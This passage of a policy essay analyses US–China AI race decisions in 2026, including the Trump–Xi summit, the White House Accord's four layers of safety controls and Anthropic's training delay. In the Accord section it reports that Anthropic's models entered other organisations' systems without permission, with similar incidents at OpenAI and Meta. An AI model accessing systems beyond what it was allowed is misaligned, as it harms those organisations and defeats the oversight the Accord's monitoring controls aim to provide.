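Trump answered Amodei the next day, during a visit to Ireland. He accepted that there could be some guardrails but gave no details, and said that unidentified "negative forces" were warning about things that wouldn't happen. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins." Superville and Tang also report that he thought winning would help address the risks.

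This last argument resembles Tan's model, in which a state that trusts its own AI more than its rival's has a reason to hurry. But Trump mostly denied that the danger was serious. In the race models, a leader that doesn't fear a disaster has no reason to slow down, however large its lead. Trump's reply is therefore poor evidence of how a leading government would act if it took the danger seriously.

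House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and proposed a meeting of industry leaders, but he also said that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the top Democrat in the House, wanted Congress to act so that development could slow down. Neither proposed specific measures. Both had access to the same public evidence about the gap, so their disagreement probably had more to do with party and how they judged the danger than with the size of the gap.

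The White House was leaving restraint to the AI companies. David Sacks, who helps lead a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the companies to slow down by themselves. Superville and Tang report his argument that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. One company can hold back alone, but an agreement between competitors is harder. Amodei, whose company was the most in favor of restraint, had warned that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support, which the company was asking for.

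### The Trump–Xi summit

Xi visited Washington in late September. A week earlier, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) had said in its headline that each country saw the other as the problem.

At the White House, Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control and spoke of a shared responsibility to advance human development (The New Indian Express, *Trump hails 'great friendship'*, 2026). His main request was that the two countries "strengthen cooperation" on AI (Human Events, *Xi tells Trump US, China should 'strengthen cooperation' on AI*, 2026). Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts even with Xi's.

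On September 25, as part of a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two leaders didn't agree on any limits on AI, and Trump said they hadn't spent much time on the subject. Other results included Chinese purchases of American coal and lower tariffs on some goods. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a Manila Times report, described the summit as short on breakthroughs.

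China did not immediately comment on the AI safety channel. Trump wanted to rename AI "super intelligence." The White House said he and Xi had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that China respected the American choice.

The channel could help if an AI system caused an accident that one side might mistake for an attack. It doesn't weaken either country's position in the race, so it isn't restraint. It also covers incidents, not progress, so neither government would learn from it whether the other had sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competitors need that information to keep to a slow pace.

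On September 26 Trump told reporters why he didn't want to go as far as combining US and Chinese AI efforts. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He also said that the United States would not slow AI down, and compared fears about AI to what he considers hoaxes, such as climate change.

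Trump's refusal is the clearest public case of a national leader citing his country's lead in AI as the reason not to cooperate. It fits Stafford and Trager's model, in which a state that is far enough ahead prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. But Trump gave no figure or source for the lead, and he had other reasons. On September 29 he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

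His wording also suggests that he took cooperation to mean sharing technology. But two countries can agree to report accidents, or even to slow down, without showing each other how their best models work, so his argument is much stronger against sharing research than against such agreements.

### The charge that slowing down is containment

As Xi arrived, Global Times published interviews with experts who called both positions in the American debate ways to contain China. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, repeated the accusation and attributed both positions to American anxiety about Chinese competition.

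Amodei's essays support part of this. He wants the United States to keep its lead and its export controls while development slows, and he writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. By agreeing to this, China would accept a slower race in which it stayed behind. The Soviet Union refused a similar offer in 1964, a freeze on strategic arms.

But wanting to keep a lead doesn't make the safety concerns false. Amodei's evidence of danger came from American laboratories, including his own, and the first step of his plan applied to Anthropic whatever China did. The charge is also weak against Trump and Johnson, who refused to slow down. Going as fast as possible might keep China behind, but it is hard to see that as the same policy as a slowdown.

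Global Times belongs to the Communist Party, so the interviews may show what the party wanted readers to hear more than what Chinese officials privately believed. The foreign ministry was more conciliatory, saying after the summit that all parties could strengthen exchanges and seek consensus on AI.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of protection for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

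1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these groups.

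The part about break-ins came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents during testing. All three companies are American, so the country's lead in AI had not made its laboratories careful enough to prevent such failures. Chinese laboratories aren't necessarily safer, since they may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

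The Accord is much weaker than what Amodei had proposed:

| | Amodei's September plan | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and examine training as well as finished models | An outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the company's controls work |
| Limits on pace | Companies in democracies agree on limits, with government support | None in the four layers |
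| Legal force | Governments require other leading companies to accept evaluators | None |
| China | Coordination, as far as each side can verify that the other complies | Not part of the four layers |

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The agreement creates no new laws but allows for them later. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, Basu reports.

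If companies follow the Accord, they will spend more on safety, and an auditor might find a problem that delays a model. But the Accord doesn't require a company to stop when its safety work falls behind. The government could sign it without agreeing to anything that would definitely reduce the American lead.

### The chip rule and Anthropic's delay

In November the United States took a clearer step to deny China computing power by restricting the American chips that Chinese laboratories rent in foreign data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month.

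The rule could slow Chinese development considerably. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. That would extend the American lead, and an American government could use the extra time for safety. But the Trump administration had already said it didn't want to slow down, so the rule is better evidence of pressing the advantage than of preparing for restraint.

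On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to improve security and alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

In the same essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, evaluators inside companies, and a pace that leaves time for safety work. It would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development. He presented Anthropic's measures as first steps toward following these rules voluntarily.

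The delay probably achieved very little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and other laboratories don't have to wait. Two or three days is between 1 and 2 percent of a six-month national lead, so the delay gave China almost no chance to catch up.

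### Restraint by companies and by states

Anthropic's delay is restraint in a narrow sense, because the company slowed down somewhat while its competitors did not. It doesn't show that the United States used its lead for safety, because the government didn't order the delay and other American laboratories could maintain the country's lead by continuing to work.

The company may also have gained from it. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top," in which responsible practices attract talented staff and sometimes customers, and competitors then copy them. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. If he is right, a careful company recovers part of what it loses by slowing down. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though as its chief executive he has an interest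 in saying so.

A state has fewer ways than a company to make up for what it loses by slowing down. It doesn't win customers away from China by being careful, and politicians who slow development may be blamed for lost growth or military advantage. So even a much larger sacrifice by Anthropic would be weak evidence that a government would do the same.

Neither government clearly gave up speed in these events. Washington refused to slow down, and its main safety agreement left the pace to companies. Beijing called for cooperation, but it also promoted faster development at home, and Xi's proposals at the summit didn't commit Chinese laboratories to slow down first. A country that is behind risks little by calling for joint restraint when it expects the leader to refuse.

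### Did confidential reports change any of these decisions?

None of the public explanations described here refers to a confidential laboratory report. Trump talked about winning, American companies and exaggerated fears. Amodei cited faster progress and a safety incident that was already public. The Accord's wording on hacking also followed public disclosures.

Officials could still have seen private evidence. CAISI has agreements to test unreleased American models, and intelligence agencies may know something about Chinese ones. Trump would have had good reason not to mention such evidence when he said that the United States was leading by a lot. But he had said much the same in July, and he had preferred speed since January 2025. To show that a report changed his mind, we would need to find a decision that changed after he received it.

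Private information is more likely to have influenced chip policy. The U.S. government allowed H200 sales in December 2025 but restricted rented computing power in November 2026, and what it learned privately about Chinese laboratories' use of foreign data centers could have contributed to the change. So could Kimi K3's public success, or pressure from Congress and American companies. Information about rented chips would also show how China was catching up, rather than confirm how far behind it was.

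Anthropic's delay has a similar problem. The company knew far more about its unreleased models than the public did, and may have acted on that knowledge. But a company acting on its private tests is different from a government responding to a confidential report, and the reasons Amodei gave were about security and alignment, not the lead over China.
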